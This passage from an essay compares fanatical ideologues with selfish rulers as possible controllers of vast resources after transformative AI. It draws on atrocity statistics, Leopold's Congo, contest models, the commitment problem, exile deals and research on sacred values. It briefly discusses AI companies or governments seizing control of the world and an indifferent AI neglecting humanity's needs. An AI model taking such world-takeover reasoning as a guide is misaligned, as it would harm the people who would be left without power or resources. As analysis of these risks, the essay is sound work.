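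"Fanatical Ideologues and Selfish Rulers as Controllers of Vast Resources" sorts the events with more than 500,000 deaths by motive. These events killed 253 million people. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of the deaths (69%) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16%). The other 39 million are in neither group, presumably because the motives were too mixed or unclear to classify.

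The 69% is the share of deaths in which fanatics were heavily involved. The share that would not have happened without them must be smaller, because Althaus and co-authors claim only that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes of the eight atrocities. They think it was plausibly the single most important cause of some, especially the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution.

Other counts vary widely because they include different things. *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention* (Anderton and Brauer, 2019) gives a conservative figure of about 100 million deaths from mass atrocities since 1900. *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) cites a range of 60 to 150 million for mass killing in the twentieth century, compared with 34 million battle deaths.

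### Choices behind the count

A few huge events dominate the total, so how one classifies them matters more than the exact death tolls. A critic would have to reclassify about 48 million deaths to bring the fanatical share below half, and no single event except the Second World War is that large.

A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected to classifying much of World War II as ideological. The reader compared ideology to a little man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. In the reader's view, Germany's grievances after 1918 might have led to war anyway, and Japan's war with the United States had less to do with ideology. The reader did blame ideology for atrocities like Stalin's Great Purge, which were useless even to the people who ordered them.

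This is partly right. A Germany without Nazism might well have fought Poland over borders. But it is hard to imagine a non-Nazi Germany invading the Soviet Union with a plan to seize so much grain that its own officials expected tens of millions of people to starve.

It is also hard to tell whether a creed caused a mass killing or only excused it. *Body Count*, which lists over 3,000 violent clashes between the years 0 and 2008, tests the casual observation that appeals to God accompany nearly every conflict. If they do, we learn little about why an atrocity happened by finding that the killers professed a creed. Even Genghis Khan, who tolerated other religions, may have had a creed, since some scholars think he came to believe that the sky god Tengri had given him the right to rule the world.

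The count starts in 1800, so it leaves out Genghis Khan, the conquest of the Americas, the Crusades and Europe's wars of religion. The excluded killers include both the greedy and the fanatical. Adjusting for world population would make less difference than changing the start date. The Taiping Rebellion's toll would rise to the equivalent of about 150 million deaths today, and the Napoleonic Wars would probably enter the top ten, leaving seven fanatical entries instead of eight.

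The decision to count only intentional deaths matters more. Someone suggested to Althaus that it was circular to select deliberate killings and then find that fanatics had committed most of them. Althaus replied that people also kill on purpose for resources, strategy or personal glory, so the result could have been different. That answers the charge of circularity, but the rule still makes greedy rulers look less deadly relative to fanatics. A greedy ruler often kills by taking people's food or labour without caring what happens to them, so excluding careless deaths will tend to leave out more of his victims than of a fanatic's.

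Althaus and co-authors also can't apply the rule evenly, because nineteenth-century records rarely distinguish violent deaths from those caused by hunger and disease. They therefore include all the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion, in Leopold's Congo and in the Dungan Revolt, a Muslim uprising in north-west China. They estimate that direct violence caused only about half the deaths in the two Chinese cases. The Taiping Rebellion killed more than 20 million people, but excluding 10 million of those deaths would lower the fanatical share only from 69% to about 67%.

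### Famines and the slave trades

The count includes the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse to crush movements for independence, though historians still argue about his intentions. The count leaves out the famines of British India (25 to 30 million deaths) and the Great Leap Forward (about 30 million). The table adds them, with the Great Leap Forward on the fanatical side and India on the other.

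| Events counted | Total deaths (millions) | Fanatical | Non-fanatical | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 253 | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| With the Great Leap and British India | 308–313 | 65–66% | 21–22% | about 13% |
| With British India only | 278–283 | 61–63% | 23–25% | 14% |
| With both famines and all slave-trade deaths | 338–343 | about 60% | 28–29% | 11–12% |

Fanatics keep their majority in every row, but greed and indifference look considerably worse once the careless deaths are included.

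In the famines of British India, greed is hard to separate from doctrine. When crops failed in Bihar in 1873–74, the British official Richard Temple imported nearly half a million tonnes of rice from Burma, and hardly anyone starved. Critics accused him of wasting money. During a much larger famine in 1876–78, the government sent him south to keep costs down, and he cut the daily ration for men on relief works to about a pound of grain. Merchants kept exporting wheat to Britain. About 5.5 to 10 million people died.

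Temple had already shown that the government could prevent a famine, so ignorance doesn't explain what happened. The government wanted to save money, and many officials also believed that interfering with the grain trade would do more harm than good. If we counted that belief as fanaticism, the fanatical share in the second row would rise to about 75%. But the officials did not regard hungry peasants as evil, and would presumably have been glad to see them fed if it cost nothing. A ruler with unlimited food and machines to deliver it could save everyone at almost no cost, but only if he cared enough to give the order.

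The slave trades are a clearer case of killing for profit. Althaus and co-authors say that the Atlantic and the Arab or Islamic trades each killed over 15 million people, mostly before 1800. Nearly a third of the Africans shipped across the Atlantic left after 1800, so a proportionate share of the Atlantic deaths would add about 5 million to the non-fanatical total. The last row of the table adds all 30 million deaths from both trades. This exaggerates the change, because a fair count that included deaths before 1800 would also include religious wars and persecutions from that period.

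Slavery also shows that needing people's labour doesn't reliably protect them. In much of the Caribbean, sugar planters found it cheaper to work people to death and buy replacements than to let them raise families. In the United States, which banned the import of slaves from 1808, replacements cost more and the enslaved population grew, though planters there were not obviously kinder.

### Whether fanatics simply had bigger states

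Hitler, Stalin and Mao controlled three of the most powerful states of their time. If fanatics happened to rule larger countries than greedy men did, their death tolls would be larger even if their motives were no worse.

Some of the difference seems to come from the kind of state. Totalitarian regimes were responsible for 153 million of the 253 million deaths, and fanatical actors caused 138 million of those. Fanatical actors caused only 36 million of the remaining 100 million deaths, which occurred under other regimes or at the hands of non-state groups.

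Fanatics often build totalitarian states, though, because they need them to carry out their plans, so excluding those states from the comparison leaves out some of the harm that fanaticism does. But fanaticism isn't to blame for everything that made these states deadly. Lenin's party created the secret police and the one-party state, but it inherited Russia's vast population.

Death rates partly adjust for differences in population. The Khmer Rouge ruled a poor country of about 8 million people from 1975 to 1979, and some 1.5 to 2 million of them died, or around 6% of the population a year. In the Congo under Leopold, the yearly loss was about 0.4% to 2%, depending on the estimate. Cambodia is good evidence that a fanatical movement doesn't need a powerful state to kill on a huge scale.

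However, Francisco Macías Nguema, who ruled Equatorial Guinea from 1968 to 1979, had no developed doctrine. He killed perhaps tens of thousands of the country's roughly 300,000 people, and many more fled. If he killed 50,000, that was about 1.5% of the population a year, so paranoia without ideology can apparently be nearly as deadly as Leopold's greed was at its worst.

Harff avoided the problem in a different way, by counting each crisis once, however many people died in it, so that a few large countries could not dominate the result. She linked a higher risk of genocide and political mass murder to exclusionary ideologies, which she defined as belief systems that justify restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people.

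Her definition is broader than fanaticism, since it covers rigid anti-communism and apartheid as well as communism and militant religion. She found a similar increase in risk where the elite came mainly from an ethnic minority, and where a country traded little with others. Ideology is therefore one risk among several, but a country's size can't easily explain its effect.

Nam Kyu Kim's *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2018) used yearly data on countries from 1955 to 2004 and found that leaders who had come to power through revolutions were more likely than others to begin a genocide or political mass murder, and remained so long after they took office. Kim attributes this partly to their commitment to transforming society and partly to the disciplined organisations they had built while fighting for power. He also found evidence that exclusionary ideologies helped motivate them.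 The result is consistent with the view that fanatical leaders are dangerous, but revolutionary leaders are also unusually willing to take risks and used to violence, so it can't show how much of the killing came from doctrine alone.

### Killing as a strategy

Many scholars think that leaders usually kill civilians to achieve some other goal. In *Final Solutions* (2004), Benjamin Valentino defined mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. He argued that small groups of leaders choose it when they believe it will solve a problem that milder methods have not.

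Guerrillas rely on civilians for food, shelter and information. An army that can't find the guerrillas may decide to kill or drive out the civilians. Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay studied wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was especially likely where guerrillas had strong civilian support and were a serious threat.

Just Security, an online forum on law and security, describes this as the prevailing view among scholars of modern conflict. On this view, Serbian and Croatian forces carried out ethnic cleansing to secure territory and win nationalist support, and Islamist rebels in Algeria massacred civilians to control the areas where they fought. Liberal democracies bombed cities in Germany, Japan, Korea and Vietnam to weaken the enemy.

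If Valentino is right, a ruler who had permanently defeated his rivals would lose many of the usual reasons for mass killing, whether he was selfish or fanatical. He would have no guerrillas to starve out and no border to secure. But strategic killing can also serve an ideological goal. In Valentino's communist cases, the regimes wanted to take land from millions of peasants quickly and used terror when the peasants resisted. Their plan to remake the countryside came from doctrine, and winning the civil war had only made it easier to carry out.

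Leader Maynard (2014), in *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, complained that scholars make ideology central to their explanations of mass atrocities but define it vaguely, if at all. In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), he argued that ideology matters even though most killers are not zealots. Some people believe the doctrine deeply, while others accept only a few of its claims, such as that a certain minority is plotting treason. Others go along because their colleagues do, or repeat its phrases to get promoted. A hardline ideology also makes killing look like an ordinary act of national defence, so people who feel little hatred can take part.

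His account complicates the count of atrocities, because many of the people who carried out "fanatical" killings were not fanatics. If loyal machines replaced these half-believers, a doctrine could do harm only when the ruler or the few people around him actually believed it.

A ruler who believes in an imaginary enemy may keep believing in it after he has defeated all his real ones, so even perfect security might not reassure him. The Nazis accused Jews of running a world conspiracy, though Jews had never threatened Germany.

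### Leopold's Congo

Leopold II was already a king with several palaces when the European powers and the United States recognised him as sovereign of the Congo in 1885. Leopold, who never visited the Congo, had promised to open it to free trade and suppress the slave trade there.

Leopold's government declared all "vacant" land, which meant nearly everything outside villages and fields, to be state property. In the early 1890s it also claimed the ivory and wild rubber on that land. John Dunlop had begun making air-filled tyres in 1888, and the price of rubber was rising. Planters in Asia were starting to grow rubber trees, which take years to mature, so Leopold had reason to sell as much wild rubber as he could before plantation rubber became plentiful. The Congo exported about 100 tonnes of rubber in 1890 and about 6,000 in 1901.

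Wild rubber came from vines scattered through the forest, and collecting it was slow, painful work that few people would do for the trinkets Leopold's agents offered. So the agents held women hostage until their husbands brought in enough rubber. In the territory of ABIR, one of the companies to which Leopold granted land, a man's quota was about three to four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, and collecting it could take nearly all his time.

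Leopold's army, the Force Publique, attacked villages that refused to gather rubber. Officers often demanded a severed hand for each bullet a soldier fired, as proof that he had not used it for hunting, and soldiers who had gone hunting sometimes cut hands from living people. Agents earned larger commissions the more rubber they collected and the more cheaply they got it. In 1897 the rubber company ABIR spent 1.35 francs collecting and shipping each kilogram, which it could sell in Antwerp for as much as 10 francs.

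People who hid in the forest could not tend their crops, and many starved. Others died of sleeping sickness and smallpox, and fewer women had children. Nobody took a census until 1924, when the population was about 10 million, so estimates of the loss vary widely. Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) puts the loss at about 10 million, following earlier judgments that the population had halved. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson estimates a decline of 1 to 5 million. Both estimates are of population decline, so they include children who were never born as well as people who died.

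Racism made all this easier. Althaus and co-authors acknowledge that it contributed, but still classify the case as greed. That seems right, because Leopold had no use for the deaths. He needed workers to collect rubber, and over time the terror ruined his supply of them.

In November 1943, the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers in two days in the Lublin district of occupied Poland. Germany was desperately short of workers, and many of the victims were producing goods for its war effort. The SS feared more uprisings like those in the Warsaw ghetto and the Sobibor death camp, but only people committed to killing every Jew would have seen mass murder as the obvious response.

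Leopold spent much of the money on monuments, his palace at Laeken and property on the French Riviera. His existing wealth clearly hadn't satisfied him. This counts against the claim that selfish wants run out early, although his whole fortune was tiny compared with the resources of even one star.

Outsiders forced Leopold to stop. Edmund Dene Morel, who worked for a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and returned with mostly soldiers, guns and ammunition. He realised that nobody was paying the Africans who gathered the rubber. In 1904 the British consul Roger Casement published a report on the abuses, and Morel founded a campaign against them. Missionaries circulated photographs of mutilated people. Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry, probably expecting it to clear him, but in 1905 it confirmed many of the charges.

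Belgium took over the Congo in 1908. The Belgian government accepted about 110 million francs of the Congo's debts, agreed to spend another 45.5 million on Leopold's building projects, and promised him 50 million in gratitude for his sacrifices. Before the handover, Leopold had the Congo state's archives burned. He gave up his colony for money once it became difficult to keep, as one would expect of a selfish ruler, but only after years of foreign pressure.

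### What machines would change

Leopold took hostages because he needed people to collect rubber. A machine that could do the work better and more cheaply would have removed that reason. Cheap rubber from Asian plantations had a similar effect within a few years of his departure, by making wild rubber hardly worth collecting. But the Belgian administration still wanted other kinds of labour, and it forced Congolese people to carry loads, work in mines and grow cotton.

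Labour-saving machines can make coercion more profitable. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 made it much faster to separate cotton fibre from seeds. People still had to pick the cotton, so planters wanted more slaves, and the number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860. Only machines that did every job would clearly end the demand for forced labour. The most dangerous period might therefore be when machines do most of the work and the work left for people becomes very valuable.

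People who are no longer needed could be killed for their share of natural resources. In *Strategic Mass Killings* (2015), Joan Esteban, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner modelled a country in which two groups compete for these resources. If peace requires sharing the revenue according to population, one group can increase its share by killing members of the other, but this also destroys the wealth they would have produced. According to Eswaran's summary of the theory and its test on data from 1950 to 2000, the incentive to kill depends on how abundant natural resources are relative to other resources and on the sizes of the groups.

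Suppose that each member of the weaker group claims $10,000 a year from the country's oil and contributes $12,000 to the rulers through work and taxes. Selfish rulers would then want to keep them alive. If machines reduce that contribution to zero, each person costs the rulers $10,000 a year. This invented example is much simpler than the published model, but it shows how automation could remove a selfish reason to spare people as well as a selfish reason to exploit them.

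This example only works if the rulers want the extra $10,000. A ruler satisfied with a tiny share of the universe would have no financial reason to kill anyone for more, but one who kept accumulating wealth, as many billionaires do, might have such a reason.

In Eswaran's model, ideology and greed act together: groups fight over land, and religious, ethnic or political hostility makes them more willing to harm one another. He studied atrocities with at least 1,000 victims between 1800 and 2020, including colonial killings and deaths from wilful neglect during famines. Religious differences between killers and victims were associated with higher death tolls overall, but ethnic differences were associated with higher tolls only when the killers had targeted a particular group. Tolls were also higher in settler colonies, as one would expect where newcomers wanted the land itself. These are correlations,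 and nearly all of them concern how many people died once an atrocity had begun, not what started it.

The standard contest model that he adapts can help separate the two motives. Suppose two equally strong groups want a piece of land worth 100 to each. If each chooses its effort to maximise its expected gain, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so its average gain is also 25. If one group's effort is 99 times as effective, each spends only about 1, and the stronger group wins 99% of the time, for an average gain of about 98.

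If abundance reduced the land's value from 100 to 1, the stronger group would still gain about 0.98 on average by fighting, because it would lose almost nothing in the process. So a selfish ruler with an unbeatable machine army might take land he barely wanted. But anyone could persuade him to leave it alone by offering him something worth slightly more than 0.98.

If a fanatic also valued destroying the other group at 50, victory would be worth 150 to him before abundance and 51 afterwards. The fall in the land's value from 100 to 1 would reduce the selfish ruler's motive by 99% but the fanatic's by only 66%.

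The same model applies to a dispute about unequal power. A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* blamed the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism mainly on the conquerors' superior strength. A co-author replied that costly wars are more likely between equals, and pointed to the relative peace of 1990–2015, when the United States was dominant. Both can be right in the model, because a strong group spends less on fighting but can more easily take what it wants. For example, Leopold's Congo was one of the ten worst atrocities in the count, though it involved no great war.

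None of the killers in that count had everything they could want, so we can't learn directly from the record what either kind of ruler would do under abundance. Althaus says he would worry about fanaticism even if it had caused only a few atrocities, because the main argument concerns what fanatics want. The record can still help us guess which killings would have lost their purpose. Nazis planned to starve Soviet cities for their grain, but unlimited food would have removed the practical reason for doing so. It would not have saved the workers in Lublin, whom the SS shot even though Germany needed them.

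## Whether a selfish ruler would share if promised abundance

If abundance removes some of a selfish ruler's reasons to kill, a promise of abundance might remove his reason to seize power. Suppose everyone with a plausible chance of taking over the world, such as the heads of leading AI companies and powerful governments, were guaranteed a share of future resources large enough to meet any personal want. None of them would then gain much by seizing the rest.

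Such shares could be a small part of the total. On the saturating curve used earlier, 99 galaxies give a person 99% of the satisfaction he could get. A thousand contenders with 99 galaxies each would take up about 0.001% of 10 billion galaxies. Someone who wants to outrank everyone else would gain less from the offer.

### Dividing the gains in advance

Growth in resources can make sharing attractive even to people who always want more. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on cooperation over AI, compares taking half of all resources with taking 90%. The incentive to grab the larger share is strong if the total will grow only moderately, but much weaker if it will grow enormously.

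An example with invented numbers shows why. Two parties each have one unit of resources today. They can split the future total equally, or one of them can try to take 90% of it. If he fails, he keeps only the unit he has today. The table gives the chance of success he would need for the attempt to be worthwhile.

| Growth of the total | Linear wants | Logarithmic wants |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 45% | 65% |
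| A millionfold | 56% | 96% |

An equal split of the larger total is worth about twenty doublings to the party with logarithmic wants. Taking 90% would add less than one more, so he would be risking a great deal for very little. Growth does much less to deter the party with linear wants from trying to take more.

The best-known design of this kind is for companies. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI firms commit now to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits they might one day earn. The clause would cover only profits that a firm couldn't make without an AI breakthrough that transformed the economy. Any one firm is unlikely to make such profits, so signing costs little in expectation. For example, a firm that promised to donate half of a trillion-dollar windfall, and had a one in a thousand chance of earning it, would give up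 $500 million in expectation. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing could also bring goodwill, attract talented staff and reduce political risk.

The promise is cleverly timed, because people find it easier to promise away money they don't expect to have. But it matters only if the firm does get the money, and by then the firm might be more powerful than the courts that are supposed to make it pay.

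Forethought suggests protecting national sovereignty after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. Countries that expect to keep governing themselves would feel less need to race to build it.

### Why promises are hard to believe

The main obstacle to all such deals is the *commitment problem*, which the political scientist James Fearon described in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). It arises when two sides would both prefer an agreement to fighting, but one of them would later have a reason to break the agreement and nobody could stop it.

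*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the 1939 Soviet attack on Finland as an example. Stalin wanted Finnish land near Leningrad and offered about twice as much land elsewhere in return. The Finns feared that giving up well-defended territory would leave them unable to refuse his next demand. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed to Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following year. Finland fought, lost about a tenth of its territory and stayed independent.

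The same fear can make a ruler with modest wants dangerous. Suppose he is fully content with his share, so that owning everything would be worth no more to him. He ends up with nothing if others break their promise or if he tries to seize everything and fails. Let *q* be the chance that the promise holds and *p* the chance that a seizure succeeds. If he trusts the promise, he has a chance *q* of keeping what he wants, and if he attacks, he has a chance *p*. He should therefore attack whenever

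*p* > *q*.

If he trusts the promise at 90%, a 95% chance of success is enough. Greed doesn't enter into the calculation.

A long life makes this worse. If the chance that others break the promise is 1% per century, the promise has about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, but only a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand. A ruler who expects to live that long should attack if he has a better than 37% chance of winning everything and keeping it.

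Two such rulers can also frighten each other into a war that neither wants. If whoever strikes first has a 95% chance of winning, each has to worry that the other will strike out of fear, so each can trust the other only as far as he thinks the other trusts him.

A ruler has less reason to attack if he can defend his share himself. Suppose he thinks there is a 90% chance that others will keep their promise to share, and he has a 60% chance of holding off an attack if they break it. He then has a 96% chance of keeping his share, so a 95% chance of seizing everything is no longer enough to justify an attack. A good agreement would therefore divide the means of defence as well as the wealth.

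Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* raises the possibility that defenders in space would have a large enough advantage for each star or galaxy to govern itself without much fear of conquest. But people might still race to claim unowned stars and waste resources on sending ever faster probes. Enforcement would also have to be local, because help from the next galaxy would arrive too late.

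*What to do in a vulnerable universe* considers limiting how much anyone may own, whether to one star system or a million. Only the enforcer could then legally have enough resources to defeat a violator. Several owners might still combine their resources, and the essay leaves open how to spread the enforcer's power so that it can respond quickly and still be strong enough. An enforcer who can defeat anyone could also take everything, so the contenders would need to trust it more than they trust one another.

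### Exile for dictators

Rulers have often had to decide whether to trust an offer of a comfortable retirement. In April 1814 the powers that had defeated Napoleon gave him the island of Elba to rule and promised him two million francs a year from France. The restored French king never paid, and Napoleon heard rumours that the allies might move him somewhere more remote. In February 1815 he sailed for France with about a thousand men, and he reached Paris by 20 March. After he lost at Waterloo, the British sent him to St Helena, in the South Atlantic. He had wanted more than comfort, so regular payments might not have kept him on Elba, but without them he had less to lose by leaving.

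Exile under a foreign government's protection can solve part of the commitment problem by putting a ruler out of his enemies' reach. They may promise to leave him alone if he gives up his army, but they can change their minds once he has done so. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Haiti's Jean-Claude Duvalier went to the French Riviera.

In October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, while he was in London for medical treatment. A Spanish judge wanted to try him, although his own government had decreed an amnesty in 1978 that covered most of the crimes of its first years. Governments also agreed in 1998 to create the International Criminal Court. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) compared leaders who had presided over atrocities with leaders who had not. Before 1998 the two groups went into exile at almost identical rates.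 Since then, leaders who presided over atrocities have been about six times less likely to go into exile than the others. A general shortage of willing hosts wouldn't explain this gap, because it would have affected both groups.

Krcmaric's book *The Justice Dilemma* illustrates the change with Muammar Gaddafi, who ruled Libya from 1969. The Ugandan dictator Idi Amin fled in 1979 as Tanzanian troops and Ugandan rebels closed in on him. He went first to Gaddafi's Libya and then to Saudi Arabia, where he lived comfortably until he died in 2003. That year Gaddafi agreed to give up his chemical and nuclear weapons programmes, and in return the United States lifted sanctions and restored diplomatic relations.

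In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi, and his forces fired on protesters. The UN Security Council referred the case to the International Criminal Court, and in March Western aircraft began bombing his army. The court issued a warrant for his arrest in June. Several countries had offered him refuge, but he would have known what happened to Charles Taylor, the Liberian president whose fighters had trained in Libya. Nigeria gave Taylor asylum in 2003 but handed him over three years later, and by 2011 Taylor was on trial in The Hague. Gaddafi stayed and lost Tripoli in August. Rebels killed him near his home town of Sirte in October.

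Krcmaric's explanation fits these events, but pride may have kept Gaddafi in Libya too. Four days before the Security Council referred Libya to the court, he vowed on television to die there as a martyr. Bashar al-Assad, whom Krcmaric also named in 2018 as a ruler reluctant to leave, flew to Moscow in December 2024 as rebels took Damascus. Russia doesn't belong to the court and had fought on his side, so he had good reason to trust its protection.

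Giving a ruler a comfortable exit can harm the people he ruled. *I'll Be Back?* presents evidence that exiled leaders can destabilise their home countries. Rulers who stay at home under an amnesty can do the same. Ali Abdullah Saleh gave up Yemen's presidency in 2012 in return for immunity, and two years later he helped Houthi rebels capture the capital.

These deals also depend on having somewhere else to go. If one ruler or company won control of everything, no foreign country could protect the losers, or the winner if he later stepped down.

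### What a satisfied ruler would leave to others

So far the question has been whether a ruler would accept a share. If he has already taken everything, other people need to know whether he would give them any of it.

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson gave a selfish reason for a ruler to share. A *roving bandit* robs a village and moves on, so he takes all he can carry. A *stationary bandit* robs the same people every year, so he does better by taking only part of what they produce, which keeps them working, and by protecting them from other bandits. Olson's example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who taxed people heavily but was popular in the 1920s, partly because he had defeated a notorious roving bandit.

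Suppose a stationary bandit taxes villagers who would produce 100 sacks of grain untaxed, and one sack less for every percentage point of tax. At 100% they produce nothing. At 50% they produce 50 sacks and he takes 25, which is the most he can get. If a canal would raise output by 60% at every tax rate, his best income would rise to 40 sacks, so he would spend up to 15 sacks a year on it. He also gains more from planning ahead if he expects to stay in power, so immortality would make him more patient.

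This protection depends on the villagers having something worth taxing. If machines bring the bandit a million sacks a year, he will hardly notice the villagers' 25. Forethought warns that even democracies could become autocratic once governments no longer need people's labour for the economy or the army. In a discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, one commenter similarly expected that if AI systems outdo people at everything, people would survive "only through benevolence".

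Rulers with oil or gas are the closest thing to a test of whether a selfish ruler would share abundance. They can live well without taxing anyone's work, and some have treated their people much better than others. Qaboos spent much of Oman's oil money on roads, schools and hospitals, while Niyazov took pensions away from old people in Turkmenistan. Olson's theory that rulers provide public goods to increase their tax revenue doesn't explain the difference well, because neither man depended much on his people's taxes. Their attitudes towards their subjects probably mattered more, and they would matter even more for a ruler whose machines did all the work.

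An indifferent ruler might spare people by neglect, but he might also use up what they need without noticing. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If his machines were collecting all of that light, he would lose almost nothing by letting Earth keep its share, but he might not bother. Yudkowsky has made this argument about AI, noting that a billionaire doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is a tiny share of his fortune.

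Even a mildly kind ruler could provide for everyone, since giving each of eight billion people a star would use only about 8% of a single galaxy. It is less clear whether a smaller gift would be enough. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to the view that a permanently poor class is acceptable if its members are well off by today's standards. Famine no longer kills the poor in rich countries, but rationed medicine and homelessness still do, and the essay predicts that the poor of a much richer world will also suffer and die for lack of resources.

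Several mildly kind rulers might do more for other people than one would. Suppose each of a thousand rulers values a star spent on his hobby at 1 and a star spent on helping others at 0.01. On his own, each would spend everything on his hobby. But if they agree to give one star each to helping others, each ruler gains 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and loses 1. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses similar reasoning to argue for distributing power widely. It also warns that every ruler would prefer that the others contribute, so the agreement needs something like a tax. Millions of independent states with no way to enforce contributions would lose most of the benefit.

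*Contempt* can keep a selfish ruler from sharing, and he would lose little by acting on it. If he thinks of people without jobs as parasites, he might refuse them even a star he has no use for. He might change his mind if he got something in return, but people who own nothing couldn't offer that. They are in a much better position to bargain while he still needs their work, votes or cooperation.

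### Offers over sacred values

Bargaining with a fanatic raises a different problem, because the offer can make him angrier. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad.

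All participants considered hypothetical peace deals that required their side to make a painful compromise. A random third read only the basic deal, another third read it with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession added, in which the other side gave up something it held sacred. Each group took part in two experiments, and the table shows one experiment per group.

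| Group | Compromise | Material offer | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year from the United States and the European Union for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
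| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year from Israel to each family for ten years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Ginges and colleagues classed people as *moral absolutists* if they rejected any trade over the issue, however much it would benefit their people. By this measure, 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees were absolutists. The other participants also disliked the compromises but opposed them less when the deal included a material benefit. Adding a benefit made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal.

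Symbolic concessions did better. The odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students fell by about half, as did the odds that absolutist refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of strong support for violence fell by about three quarters. The concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that the deals would succeed, so they probably mattered because of what they expressed.

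Atran reported in a 2016 piece for the Library of Social Science that material offers had also backfired in research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. All of this evidence is about how ordinary people react to hypothetical deals, and someone who is furious at an offer may still accept it.

*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* is more encouraging about material benefits. In representative samples, both Israelis and Palestinians preferred 55 of 256 deals to the existing situation. The most popular deals included practical improvements such as freedom of movement, but also recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. The two studies are compatible because representative samples include many people who aren't absolutists. People may also accept practical benefits more readily if nobody presents them as payment for something sacred.

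Leaders respond differently to symbolic offers. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return. According to *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on the will to fight, the head of Islamic Jihad told Atran and Robert Axelrod in 2009 that he would "never accept" the existence of Israel. An apology might have led Hamad to talk, but it is hard to think of one that would have satisfied the head of Islamic Jihad.

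A symbolic concession could still help with some fanatical rulers. The fanatic Katsafanas describes feels that others threaten his value's standing when they don't accept it. If public respect for the value would satisfy him, people could offer it without giving up much materially, though they might have to give up something they hold sacred. Respect won't be enough if he needs everyone to believe in the value.

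Rulers can also make a deal over a sacred place even if their followers can't bear it. In 1229 the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II and Egypt's sultan, al-Kamil, avoided a battle for Jerusalem by agreeing that Christians would have the city for ten years while Muslims kept the Temple Mount. Muslims in Damascus mourned the loss, and the Christian patriarch banned church services in Jerusalem to protest the emperor's visit. Neither ruler was especially zealous, and each had other wars to worry about.

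A fanatic who does agree to a trade may have trouble getting anyone to believe him. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that his threats are more credible than his promises. If he thinks you are evil and deserve punishment, it is easy to believe he would hurt you and hard to believe he would keep his word. Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler in 1939, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. By contrast, people can trust a selfish ruler to keep a bargain as long as it benefits him.

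### Paying people not to attack

Paying dangerous people to be peaceful gives others a reason to become dangerous. For example, according to the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, the English king Æthelred's government paid the Vikings 10,000 pounds in 991, 24,000 in 1002 and 48,000 in 1012. The Danish king Sweyn still conquered England in 1013.

Guaranteed shares could have the same effect if only people capable of seizing the world received them. A company too weak to qualify would have a reason to build more dangerous AI until it did. Giving everyone an equal share would avoid this, because being a threat would earn nobody anything extra. But an equal share of 10 billion galaxies among 10 billion people is one galaxy each, which gives a person with saturating wants only half of all possible satisfaction. Even if defeat would leave him with nothing, he would fight for the rest if his chance of winning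 were above 50%. The strongest contenders would therefore need more than an equal share to deter them from fighting. The organisers could reduce the incentive to become dangerous by giving larger shares only to those who were already powerful before anyone proposed the scheme.

Exile deals involve a similar choice. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, Krcmaric argues that the threat of prosecution should discourage leaders from committing atrocities, but should also make those who have committed them fight for longer. Offering a leader safe exile can end one war sooner, but it can also make future dictators less afraid to commit atrocities.

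People can also bargain for more by appearing harder to satisfy. A ruler who would settle for half a galaxy has a reason to claim that only the whole universe would be enough. MacAskill has raised the more disturbing possibility that powerful agents might really change what they want, for example by coming to value suffering, so that others would have to give them more to prevent it.

A firm policy of never giving threateners more than they would otherwise have received could discourage a selfish ruler from making threats, since carrying them out would leave him worse off. It wouldn't discourage a fanatic who threatened to punish heretics, because he would want to punish them whether or not anyone gave in.

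## Whether fanaticism cools once it rules

Even if nobody can buy off or deter a fanatic, people might be able to wait for him to calm down. Revolutions have often become milder with time. If the same happened to a fanatic who controlled vast resources, he might be much like a selfish ruler after a few decades.

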